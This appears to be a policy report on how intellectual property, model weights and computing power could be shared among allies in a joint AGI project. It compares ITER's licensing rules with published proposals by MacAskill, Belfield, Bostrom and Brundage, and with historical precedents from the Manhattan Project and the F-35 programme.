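The price of a commercial licence would also be hard to check. A company that sells only API access has never licensed its weights to anyone, so an ally relying on ITER's most-favoured-customer clause would have no earlier price to compare it with.

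### Who owns a file of numbers?

The law in 2026 treats weights mainly as trade secrets. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose American chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright because they come from training rather than a human author. They are also unlikely to be patentable on their own, since American patent law doesn't cover bare numerical values. By the middle of 2026, no American court had squarely held that copyright protects weights, and companies relied on secrecy and contracts instead.

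The case against copyright in model weights is strong but not conclusive. Henderson and Lemley argue that people choose the data and the training method, but not the individual weights. They add that weights are functional, and American copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation. But courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though programmers don't write it directly. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is derived from a program that a person wrote, and weights are not.

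European law seems to lead to a similar conclusion. The French law firm Dreyfus (2026) concludes that a trained model is neither a copyright work as such nor a patentable invention without some further technical effect. It also concludes that the EU's special right for databases does not apply. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* leaves the question of the database right more open. Weights may lack the systematic arrangement that the right requires, but the EU's highest court has accepted that a topographical map can be a database.

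Training code is easier to classify. Copyright protects code that people write, but not the underlying algorithm. Chambers notes that neither copyright nor patents cover work that an AI system produces entirely on its own. If AI systems make many of the project's discoveries, even the new methods will mostly be secrets. They would still be Generated IP as long as a person or an AI system documented them. Generated IP also includes records of failed experiments, which can save another laboratory a lot of money.

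Japan would need a copy of the weights more than a license to use them, because weights are kept secret. A patent licensee can get much of the technical content from the published description, but Japan couldn't run the model itself without getting the file from the company. Article 2.2 requires Members to "ensure access" to intellectual property generated under the project's contracts, so Japan could argue that it is owed a copy. But the Article sets no deadline and doesn't define access, so the company could offer an API and call that access.

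The company also has a reason to resist sharing the file, because its legal protection depends on secrecy and could be lost in a leak. If seven governments held copies, someone could steal the file from any of them. After a leak, the company would have little legal recourse against people who had never signed an agreement with it.

### Why weights are harder to share than fusion results

ITER's results will help a country design a reactor, but building it will still take many years and a great deal of money. A file of weights is the finished system, so Japan could start using it as soon as the file reached a suitable data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms and trained models as easily shared and non-rivalrous, and therefore hard to control. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that a government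 can count and withhold.

Once an ally has a copy of a model's weights, nobody can take it back. When the weights of Meta's Llama model spread beyond the people Meta had approved, the company sent takedown requests to websites that hosted them. Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as copies multiplied and recipients contested the requests. A government would be easier to hold to its word than anonymous users, but the United States still could not verify that Japan had deleted every copy. ITER's promise that a Member keeps its licences after leaving would therefore be a much larger concession in an AGI project. It would also be worth more to Japan, because the owner of an API can cut off access within hours.

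#### How fast a copy ages

A copy keeps its abilities but soon falls behind newer models. One measure of this gap is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, or about 3.3 doublings a year, a model that came out a year after Japan's copy would handle tasks about ten times as long.

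That estimate is fairly stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent change either way would put the one-year gap at 8 to 13 times. The time horizon of any one model was much less certain.

Progress has also accelerated on a measure that doesn't involve tasks. OpenAI has published figures for how well 13 of its models, before their final stages of training, predict the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025.

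How much a model's ageing matters depends on its use. If the model could do essentially all economically useful work when it arrived, it could still do that work a year later, and that might be good enough for a hospital. For cyber defence, or for a company competing with American firms, a year-old copy could be a serious handicap. A fusion patent, by comparison, can stay useful for most of its twenty years.

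#### A model that can do research

The weights might also help Japan get around the company's refusal to share its methods. AI systems already contribute to AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the project's model could do this kind of work, Japan could use it to rediscover the training methods that the company had withheld. Trade secret law allows independent discovery, and the free licence would cover publicly sponsored AI research.

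In ITER, a Member can share an invention without sharing its ability to invent. An AGI project couldn't separate the two so easily, because whoever held the weights could use them to invent more. This may be the strongest reason for the United States to refuse to hand them over.

Japan would still need chips to test the model's ideas. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes Anthropic's doubled pace as evidence against the strongest claims that a lack of computing power will hold back AI research, but thinks a shortage could still hold it back later. An ally with few chips would reach that limit first.

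### What 9 percent of $500 billion would buy

Suppose the project costs $500 billion. This is in line with *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which predicted that the largest training runs of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Japan pays one eleventh, or about $45 billion, and the United States pays five elevenths, or about $227 billion. Suppose too that the project ends up with 11 million AI chips, a number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

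| | Equal-access rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Japan and the United States each get the whole model | The United States gets the whole model, Japan gets a weaker or later one |
| Computing time | Every Member gets the use of 1.57 million chips | Japan gets 1 million chips, the United States 5 million |

A proportional rule makes little sense for weights. Japan can't use 9 percent of them, because the model doesn't work without the rest. The project would have to give Japan a smaller model or make it wait, and neither would let the other Members do more with their own copies. They would gain only a lead over Japan, which could be valuable to a Member that competes with it. But Japan would then have paid $45 billion to help its partners get ahead of it, and might prefer to spend the money on API access or a smaller model of its own.

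Each chip can do only one job at a time, so an equal split of computing time would leave the United States, the largest payer, with 1.57 million chips instead of the 5 million it would get under a proportional rule, a loss of more than two-thirds. The United States would almost certainly refuse, and Japan could not cite ITER as a precedent, because the IP Annex deals with knowledge and does not cover the sharing of machine time.

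The most likely outcome is therefore that allies have equal rights to the weights but unequal numbers of chips. Suppose American companies add another 5 million chips, so that the United States has 10 million for running the model and Japan has 1 million. If each running copy needs ten chips, the United States can run a million copies at once and Japan 100,000. A research programme that requires 30 million days of one copy's work would take the American copies 30 days and the Japanese copies 300. By the time Japan finished, the United States could have completed nine more programmes of the same size.

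If Japan had a tenth as many chips as the United States, it would probably get more than a tenth of the benefit, because each country would give its first copies of the AGI the most valuable jobs. A country with a tenth of the chips and a tenth of the American population would have just as many copies per person. The gap in total copies matters most in research and defence, where the total amount of work can decide which country reaches a goal first.

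Allies would therefore want to bargain over chips as well as licences. Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for countries to join a US-led project. Renting chips abroad might not fully make up for a shortage at home, because ITER's rules let a Member sub-license research use only within its own territory. A Japanese university that ran the model in a Malaysian data centre might be in breach.

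### The clauses that would have to change

Negotiators would have to drop some of ITER's rules before talks over an AGI project could get very far. For example, the United States would be very unlikely to accept a duty to publish the project's scientific results. But an ally that wanted lasting access would need changes to five other parts of the rules.

The rule on Background IP is the most important. "Best efforts" would have to become a firm duty to license whatever a Member needs to run the model, adapt it and train its successor, including secrets that aren't in the delivered file. Companies would want a lot of money for this, and some might refuse. A cheaper compromise would cover only the methods for running and adapting the model, but the ally would then depend on the United States for every new generation.

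The treaty needs a separate clause for later versions of the model. The company would own the project's weights, and work outside the project would be Background IP, so the company could improve the weights with private money and owe its partners nothing for the result. For a fixed number of years, the treaty should cover any model derived from the project's weights. "Derived" would be difficult to define. A model trained on the project model's answers should probably count, but if the definition included every model that the project's AI had helped to design, it might soon cover the company's whole business. The treaty should also replace "in a timely manner" with a number of days, since a six-month delay would leave an ally with a model whose time horizon was about a third of the latest one's.

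An ally should secure an export licence that covers the weights, the methods and later versions before it pays its first instalment. Otherwise the United States could take the ally's money and then use ITER's export exception to withhold the technology. American laboratories obtained export licences to send technology to their ITER partners, which is a modest precedent. A later Congress could still override the licence, so the treaty should let an ally stop paying if that happens.

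ITER has no rule on custody because its technology is spread across many factories and documents. An AGI project would need to decide who holds the model's weights, in which data centres and under whose guard. Giving each ally a copy would protect the allies best if the US government changed its mind, but would also create the most opportunities for theft. The Members could instead control the weights jointly, or split them among themselves, as some published designs suggest. In any case they would need common security standards. When ITER's central organisation misuses a company's secrets, the remedy is compensation, which would not undo a leak of the weights.

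Finally, disputes would need a binding and much faster procedure. Mediation under Article 25 can take 90 days, and at the current pace time horizons grow by about three-quarters in that time. If mediation fails, the United States could decline arbitration. A tribunal with binding authority would help, but it could not enforce access to an American data centre. The treaty would need a remedy that the United States didn't control, such as a spare copy of the weights in a country that all the Members trusted, or enough money in a neutral account to refund Japan's $45 billion.

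## What do proposals for a joint AGI project offer contributors?

Proposals for a joint AGI project mostly offer contributors votes, profits and some use of the finished model. Four published designs are detailed enough to compare with ITER, and none of them adopts its equal-access rule. The closest design would let a licensed body in each allied country hold the model's weights, but only if the United States agreed.

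The philosopher William MacAskill published a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It would create an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership between the US government, friendly democracies and AI companies. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave AGI development to companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* described a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory.

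Shorter proposals came first. In 2023, Ho and colleagues described several possible international bodies, including one that would spread access to advanced AI. That year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed MAGIC, a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI and would share the benefits "equitably" among its members, which could still mean that members who paid more would get more. Sastry and colleagues discussed a joint AI project in their 2024 paper on computing power. Belfield, a co-author, later expanded that discussion into the allied partnership.

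| Design | Who owns the IP? | Who holds the weights? | Who learns the methods? | Do rights grow with contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER's rules, applied to AI | Whoever creates it | The company, with a duty to ensure access | Members, if the project discovered them | No |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project | Founders, who each hold one part of an encrypted file | The company that does the work | Votes and profits do |
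| Allied partnership | Not specified | The project, and perhaps a licensed body in each country | Not specified | The United States gets the most access; other terms are negotiable |
| Open global investment | The company | The company | The company | Votes and profits do |
| CERN for AI | Left open | The project | Separate teams, each of which knows a part | No |

### Equity without a licence

MacAskill's project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

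The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. The project would give 10 percent to countries in good standing, including non-members, and sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries and companies. If the project cost $500 billion and investors paid in proportion to their holdings, the United States would pay almost $290 billion and the other founders about $10 billion each on average. That is far less than the $45 billion Japan would pay under ITER's shares, but these founders would also get less in return.

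Members would get a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions, and the right to buy advanced chips. The project would own all the intellectual property, including the models, and the listed benefits do not include a licence to the weights or methods. Both members and non-members in good standing could buy API access to whichever models the project chose to open up.

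A licence to the methods would also be less useful than in ITER, because members would have to give up building rival models. They would need the project's permission for any training run above 10^27 computing operations, about 50 times Belfield's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. ITER's Members kept their national fusion programmes, where they can use the free research licence.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or passing intellectual property to a private company, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could reach the voting threshold by itself if companies, which could hold equity but not votes, bought the whole 23 percent on sale. It would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. Allies' only protection would be the founders' separate consent, which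 MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves out of the voting rule.

MacAskill describes the proposal as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. In a note to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he is now less sure that such a project is desirable. He also thinks it more likely than he did before that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe.

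### What Intelsat's members received

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explained why they favour this model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone, but it chose to build one, Intelsat, with other countries, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Under interim agreements signed in 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent. The network covered the globe by 1969.

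Intelsat also had rules on sharing technology that were close to ITER's. Members had free access to all inventions and technical data. Under more detailed rules that took effect in 1973, contractors kept ownership of what they invented, but members could use it for free in the satellite system and on fair and reasonable terms for anything else. Intelsat had to treat all its members alike. It was stricter than ITER about payments and disputes, though. A member that was three months late with a payment automatically lost its rights until it paid, and members had to take legal disputes to arbitration if they couldn't settle them.

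Intelsat gave larger users more votes but gave everyone the same access to inventions. MacAskill's 2026 design keeps the weighted votes but not the shared technology. A year earlier, he and Hadshar suggested a small group of founders with "full technological access" and a wider group with less. The 2026 list of benefits doesn't include such access, and MacAskill doesn't explain why.

One likely reason is that satellites were much less dangerous to share. Armed forces built their own secret systems, and American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. AGI would be harder to divide into civilian and military versions, because the same model could plan both a hospital's rota and a cyberattack.

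Intelsat's smaller members also gained influence over time. The 1973 agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company. MacAskill would likewise require a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But everyone in the Intelsat talks expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought's study of Intelsat acknowledges that AGI might instead make the lead grow. The United States would then have less reason to give up control.

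### Splitting custody of the weights

The United States could also break the treaty, for example by seizing the data centres once they had produced AGI. MacAskill would therefore encrypt the weights and give each founder one part. Nobody could unlock the weights unless six of the nine founders (two-thirds) agreed.

He suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a way of dividing a secret number such as the key to an encrypted file. In the simplest version, any two holders can recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. The project picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. It gives Japan the point (1, 10), Germany (2, 13) and Canada (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One point is no help, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require six holders, the project would use a curve whose highest power is x^5, since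 it takes six points to fix such a curve. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that fewer points than required reveal nothing about the key.)

Founders would have equal custody of the weights, because each would hold one part of the key regardless of its equity. Unlocking the weights would take six founders, so the United States would need five allies, and six allies could unlock them against American wishes. Any four founders could keep the weights locked. Japan would therefore need three other founders to block access, and its part of the key would not give its hospitals or research laboratories a model to use.

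Splitting the key also protects a stored file better than a model in use, because in practice the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some chips have protected areas that are harder to steal from, but Brundage noted in 2024 that a full-sized model would not fit inside them. Whoever controlled the data centre could try to copy the weights from the running machines. MacAskill would put half the computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to a kill switch for the data centres. He thinks the United States might well refuse this, and offers a milder version in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

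### Weights under licence

Belfield's allied partnership could give users access to the finished model in two ways. The project could run an API for users in all the participating countries. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and offer its own API. The model would respond faster if it ran closer to its users.

Belfield compares sending out the weights to running a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. An international agency would monitor the licensed bodies, as inspectors now monitor nuclear fuel. It would check that they didn't copy the weights or retrain the model to give it dangerous abilities.

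An allied country could therefore host a complete working copy of the project's newest model. The country would have less freedom than an ITER licensee, because the monitors could limit what it did with the copy, and Belfield doesn't promise it the methods for training the next model. The copy isn't guaranteed either, because Belfield expects the US government to notify or consult its partners but make the decisions itself, to avoid the risk of deadlock or being outvoted. Allies could negotiate terms before they joined, object during the project, and leave if they were unhappy, though the threat to leave would be weaker once they had paid and the model existed.

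Belfield considers ITER a poor precedent. ITER, CERN and the International Space Station are mainly scientific projects with little military use, and they include rival powers. Frontier AI matters far more to national security, and spies would try to steal it. Belfield prefers the precedent of the American-led F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's access depends partly on how much it pays.

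This is a good argument against inviting China or Russia, but it has less bearing on how allies should share with one another. A project could exclude all rivals and still give each member the same licences. Whether it should do so depends on how far the United States trusts its allies with the technology and what it needs from them.

### Shares in an AGI company

Under Bostrom's proposal, an AGI company based in the United States would sell shares to almost anyone, including rival governments, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Shareholders would get profits and votes. The company would own the AI models and sell products made with them. This arrangement would not need a new treaty or government funding.

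An ally could own a large part of the company and still have little say in it, because votes need not be proportional to investment. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000, and the company might reserve the 1,000-vote shares for its founders and other key parties. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes.

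A shareholder also has no right to the technology. Bostrom accepts that the US government might restrict sales of the strongest AI to other countries, or even to Americans. A Japanese pension fund could then collect dividends from the AI while Japanese hospitals were barred from buying it. The United States can limit what sensitive companies tell foreign investors, so owning shares would be a poor way to learn how the AI is built.

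Bostrom's model has the advantage of being close to what already exists. It also gives an ally some protection if the United States changes its mind. The company could keep data centres and copies of the weights abroad, so that the American government couldn't seize everything. Rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would also have a reason to oppose a seizure. This protects an ally's investment better than it protects the ally's access to AI.

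### Weaker models for everyone

Members of Brundage's CERN for AI would first learn to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers and agree on a plan for keeping AI safe. They would combine their methods and computing power to train much stronger models only after that. Brundage also suggests trying to keep different methods in separate teams within the project, so that no single leaker could reveal them all. An engineer on loan from Japan might therefore go home knowing only part of how the model was made.

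The project would then share its AI with the whole world. People everywhere could send a limited number of requests to the best model and use weaker versions more freely. Some of these might be distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The project could also send weaker models to secure data centres abroad, or publish their weights.

Under Brundage's proposal, as under ITER's rule, access would not depend on how much a country contributed. But ITER reserves its licences for Members, while Brundage's project would also serve countries that had paid nothing. This is fairer to poor countries, but it gives a rich ally less reason to pay. The ally's main rewards would be influence over the project and a lower risk of dangerous competition. The proposal leaves open who would own the intellectual property and how anyone would make money from it, and both questions would matter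 a great deal to the companies involved.

### Proposals from allied countries in 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They asked for more control over how companies develop AI, not for the technology itself.

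Research institutes have focused on how allies could improve their bargaining position. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep some technological independence by working together, though none can match the United States or China alone. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help bring them together. Such coordination would matter in talks over an AGI project, since the European countries got better terms from Intelsat by negotiating as a bloc.

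According to Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, a proposal called Europe2031 would have European governments offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to companies that build data centres, in return for access to frontier models. Caffarra is a critic of the proposal and thinks the bargain would make Europe more dependent on American companies. The criticism has some merit, because hosting a company's chips does not give a country the right to keep its model, although data centres on European soil would give governments something to withhold in a dispute.

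Another approach is to avoid depending on American permission. TechNews' *拒絕 AI 壟斷，中等強國組「開源聯盟」奪回全球科技主權* (2026) reported in July that Mozilla's president favoured open-source AI led by middle powers, after the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Open weights would go further than ITER's rule, because countries that had contributed nothing could use them too. That would protect users from being cut off, but it would also let every rival use the model.

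More detailed plans may follow. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on what middle powers could contribute, from chips and data centres to independent testing.

### The case for giving every ally a copy

A copy of the weights would protect an ally even if the United States broke its promises, since nobody could switch the copy off from abroad. MacAskill's split key would offer weaker protection. If the United States secretly kept a decrypted copy, the other founders could no longer restrain it by withholding their parts of the key, and they would have no model of their own.

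Wider access could also make the project safer for people outside the United States. MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because that country's leader might use it to become a dictator. Several governments with equally capable models could watch and resist one another. The United States would probably have many more chips, so the check would be incomplete, but it would be better than one government having the only copy.

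Equal access would also be fairer. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, as Bostrom points out, and AGI would affect everyone. A project that shared its results among several democracies would have a better, though still modest, claim to act for people outside the United States. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have roughly 9 percent of the world's population, and he calls the arrangement unjust to most of the rest.

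The argument for equal access most likely to persuade Washington is that allies might not join without it. In MacAskill's design, an ally would pay about $10 billion and then buy API access much as a non-member does, so it might decide to keep the money and just be a customer. Allies also control things the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and firms in Japan and South Korea supply other parts of the process. If these countries withheld their contributions, they could slow an American project or start one of their own.

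Belfield doubts that the allies would achieve much alone, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on the United States to defend them against China. But the allies could have some influence without building a better model than the Americans if they made an American project slower or more expensive than one that shared its results.

### The case against it

More copies would give thieves more places to steal from, and a single leak would be enough to give the model to every country the project wanted to exclude. Suppose each of nine founders had a full copy and a 2 percent chance of losing it to thieves each year. The chance of at least one copy leaking would be 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17 percent. If thieves instead had to steal six of nine parts of a key, with the same risk for each part, the chance of a leak would be about five in a billion. These numbers assume that the thefts are independent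 and that nobody attacks the running model, so they exaggerate the benefit of splitting the key.

People can leak methods as well. Bostrom worries that an international project would struggle to stop staff from taking ideas or code home, since they would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

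Belfield replies that several of the other atomic spies were American, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with the Five Eyes. It also develops military technology with its partners in NATO and AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and Australia. His reply is stronger for a joint project in the United States, where American agencies would provide the security, than for copies held abroad. Also, four of MacAskill's nine founders are outside the Five Eyes. Strict security would disadvantage allies too. Many secret government facilities employ only citizens, and a similar rule would keep out allied engineers who could otherwise learn the methods by working on the project.

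An ally might also misuse its copy. A government with the weights could remove the model's safeguards and use it to spy on its own citizens or attack another country's computers. A later government might do so even if the one that signed the treaty would not. Belfield's monitors could discourage this, but they couldn't force a sovereign state to delete the weights. The United States could misuse the model too, so giving it the only copy would not solve the problem. MacAskill's split key is meant to restrain the United States as well as its allies.

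The United States may refuse to give allies copies of the model. It leads in AI and would be giving up a military and commercial advantage, and American companies would lose control of their most valuable product. MacAskill doubts that the United States would let allies have kill switches. Copies are easier to accept in one respect, because an ally could not use one to stop American work, but they would end the American monopoly on the model. An ally therefore has a better chance of getting Belfield's monitored copy than an unrestricted one.

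An ally's chances of getting access to the technology also depend on when it asks. The United States could come to need its allies less if it built its own chip industry or already had enough chips to develop AGI, according to Forethought's study of Intelsat. Allies that supply chips or chipmaking machines would therefore do best to settle the terms of access before they deliver them.

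## What has the United States shared with allies that helped build strategic technology?

The United States has shared a lot with its allies but has usually kept control of the technology that mattered most. After the Second World War it stopped sharing most atomic secrets with Britain and Canada, even though both had helped build the bomb. It resumed sharing with Britain only after Britain had its own hydrogen bomb. Britain later paid about $2 billion towards developing the F-35 fighter but didn't get the aircraft's source code. In AI, allies can use American models and sometimes test them early, but in June 2026 a US government order took two leading models offline within hours.

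### Britain's shrinking lead

Britain was ahead of the United States in early atomic research. In March 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, when most scientists had assumed it would take tons. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, and Britain passed the committee's findings to the Americans.

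This was the best moment for Britain to negotiate. American officials suggested a joint project that August, and Roosevelt wrote to Churchill about one in October. The British kept their programme separate, partly because they doubted American security. (Soviet spies had in fact already got into the British project.)

A year later Britain had much less to offer. It spent about £430,000 a year on research and development, while the Americans spent £8.75 million and had placed £100 million of construction contracts. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill in July 1942 that Britain still had something to contribute to a merger, but "soon we shall have little or none". Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, thought his country was doing 90 percent of the work and saw no reason to share more than it had to. In December, Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only what it could use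 during the war. Britain stopped sending scientists and information in protest, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether.

Britain looked into building an atomic bomb alone. One uranium enrichment plant would have cost up to £50 million, and a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war in Europe. Meanwhile, the Americans decided they could still use some British experts, above all James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. In July 1943, Roosevelt ordered a full exchange of information with Britain.

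### What the Quebec Agreement promised

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each country promised not to use the atomic bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Canada did not sign the agreement, but it got a seat because Churchill suggested it and Roosevelt agreed, according to a letter to the Canadian prime minister in the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

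The agreement set different sharing rules for different kinds of information. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives committee members and their immediate advisers "complete interchange" of information. Scientists were also to exchange ideas fully, but only with people working on the same part of the problem. For the design and operation of large plants, the committee would decide case by case what to share. Britain had the most to learn about these plants, since they were the most expensive part of the project and almost all of them were in the United States, but the agreement's promise to share was weakest there.

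In the Quebec Agreement, Britain also gave up any claim to commercial benefits beyond what the US President considered "fair and just". The agreement cited the "heavy burden of production" that the United States was carrying. The larger contributor set the terms, whereas in ITER a Member that pays five times as much as another gets the same commercial rights.

Britain and Canada both contributed a lot to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Britain supplied powdered nickel for one of the enrichment processes and sent a team to the Los Alamos laboratory, where four of its members became group leaders. Canada supplied uranium and heavy water, and hosted a laboratory in Montreal that designed some of the world's first nuclear reactors.

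In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill went further and recorded in a memorandum that full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. On paper this came close to ITER's irrevocable licences, since neither side could withdraw alone. But it was a secret note between two leaders, and Roosevelt died seven months later. American officials could not find their copy because somebody had filed it with papers on naval equipment.

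### How Congress ended the sharing

Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a new memorandum in November 1945 that called for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what this meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a briefing paper by a US State Department official, Arneson, gives the best short account. Attlee said Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it restart. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it would oblige the United States to help build a British plutonium plant.

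The new United Nations Charter made an agreement harder still, because it required members to register their treaties and the Americans feared that publicity would upset talks on international control of atomic energy. They also worried about plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. In an AGI project, an ally's poor security would be an equally convenient reason to withhold model weights, though sometimes the concern would be justified.

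The Atomic Energy Act, which became law in August 1946, barred officials from giving other countries "restricted data", a category that covered atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for power. The Act made no exception for the countries that had helped build the bomb. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, because it was secret. The last British government employee left Los Alamos in April 1947.

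Terms like ITER's would have only partly helped Britain. Britain would have kept a legal right to use the inventions, and its scientists could have gone on using what they had already learned. But it mainly lacked drawings and operating experience from the American plants, and ITER's export control exception would have let the United States withhold those.

### What Britain had to trade

Britain still had uranium ore. In July 1946 the allies agreed to divide new supplies equally, and Britain's stocks grew well beyond its needs while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the United States reopened negotiations. Four of the five US objectives that Arneson lists were about getting more ore, and the fifth was to tidy up the wartime agreements.

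In January 1948, the United States, Britain and Canada reached an informal arrangement called the modus vivendi. It gave the United States most of the available uranium, and Britain and Canada got cooperation in nine agreed areas, as far as national laws allowed. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, so Britain lost its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. Arneson admitted that the Americans shared less under this arrangement than Britain wanted, and blamed the 1946 Act.

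So Britain gave the United States something it badly needed in exchange for limited cooperation that American law could restrict further. Allies that supply chipmaking equipment to an AGI project could make the same mistake if they accepted a promise subject to existing and future US law.

Britain had meanwhile decided to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design in November 1957. The following summer Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own nuclear weapons. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Britain gained access to American weapon designs and bought a reactor for its first nuclear submarine. Canada had also helped with the original project, but it did not qualify for the same access because it had no weapons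 programme.

Britain's own success was probably not the only reason the United States shared, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener on allied science. But the condition in the law is clear, and the United States shared most freely with the ally that had the least left to learn from it. The same pattern would be a problem for the founding members of MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, who would have to give up building rival models. If the United States later stopped sharing, they would be in Britain's position after 1945 and would have to restart their own programmes from behind.

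The 1958 agreement is also the best evidence that the United States can share its most sensitive technology for a long time. It has lasted more than sixty years, through changes of government, with a much weaker ally. The wartime promises were easier to break because they were secret and Congress had never approved them. An AGI treaty that Congress had debated and approved would be much harder to break, though a later Congress could still undo it.

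### The F-35's three levels of partnership

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin developed for the United States and eight partner countries. Partners joined the development phase at one of three levels, depending mainly on how much they paid.

| Level | Partners | Contribution to development | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | About $2 billion | Staff in senior programme posts and a real say in the aircraft's requirements |
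| 2 | Italy, the Netherlands | About $1 billion and $800 million | Fewer staff and less say |
| 3 | Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway | Roughly $100 million to $175 million each | A small presence in the programme office, and information on whether the aircraft would suit them |

This is the proportional rule that Belfield recommends for an allied AI project. Partners that paid more had more influence over the design, but partners at every level received some benefits. They did not have to pay the surcharge that the United States normally adds to foreign sales to recover development costs. They also had priority over other buyers for deliveries, and their companies could compete for contracts. Unlike ITER's Members, they had no guaranteed share of the work.

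#### The source code

No level of partnership in the F-35 programme came with the aircraft's source code, which engineers need to change its software. Without it, Britain could not add a British missile or fix a software fault by itself. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and modify its jets independently. In May, George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its F-35s. Britain joined the programme's next phase that December.

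The phrase turned out not to cover the source code. In November 2009, an American official in charge of the programme's international affairs said that no partner would get it, not even Britain. The United States instead arranged for allies to work on some of the software in American facilities. At an air force base in Florida, British and Australian staff prepare the data files that help their jets recognise enemy radars. They can adapt the aircraft to the threats they expect, but they can't rewrite its core software.

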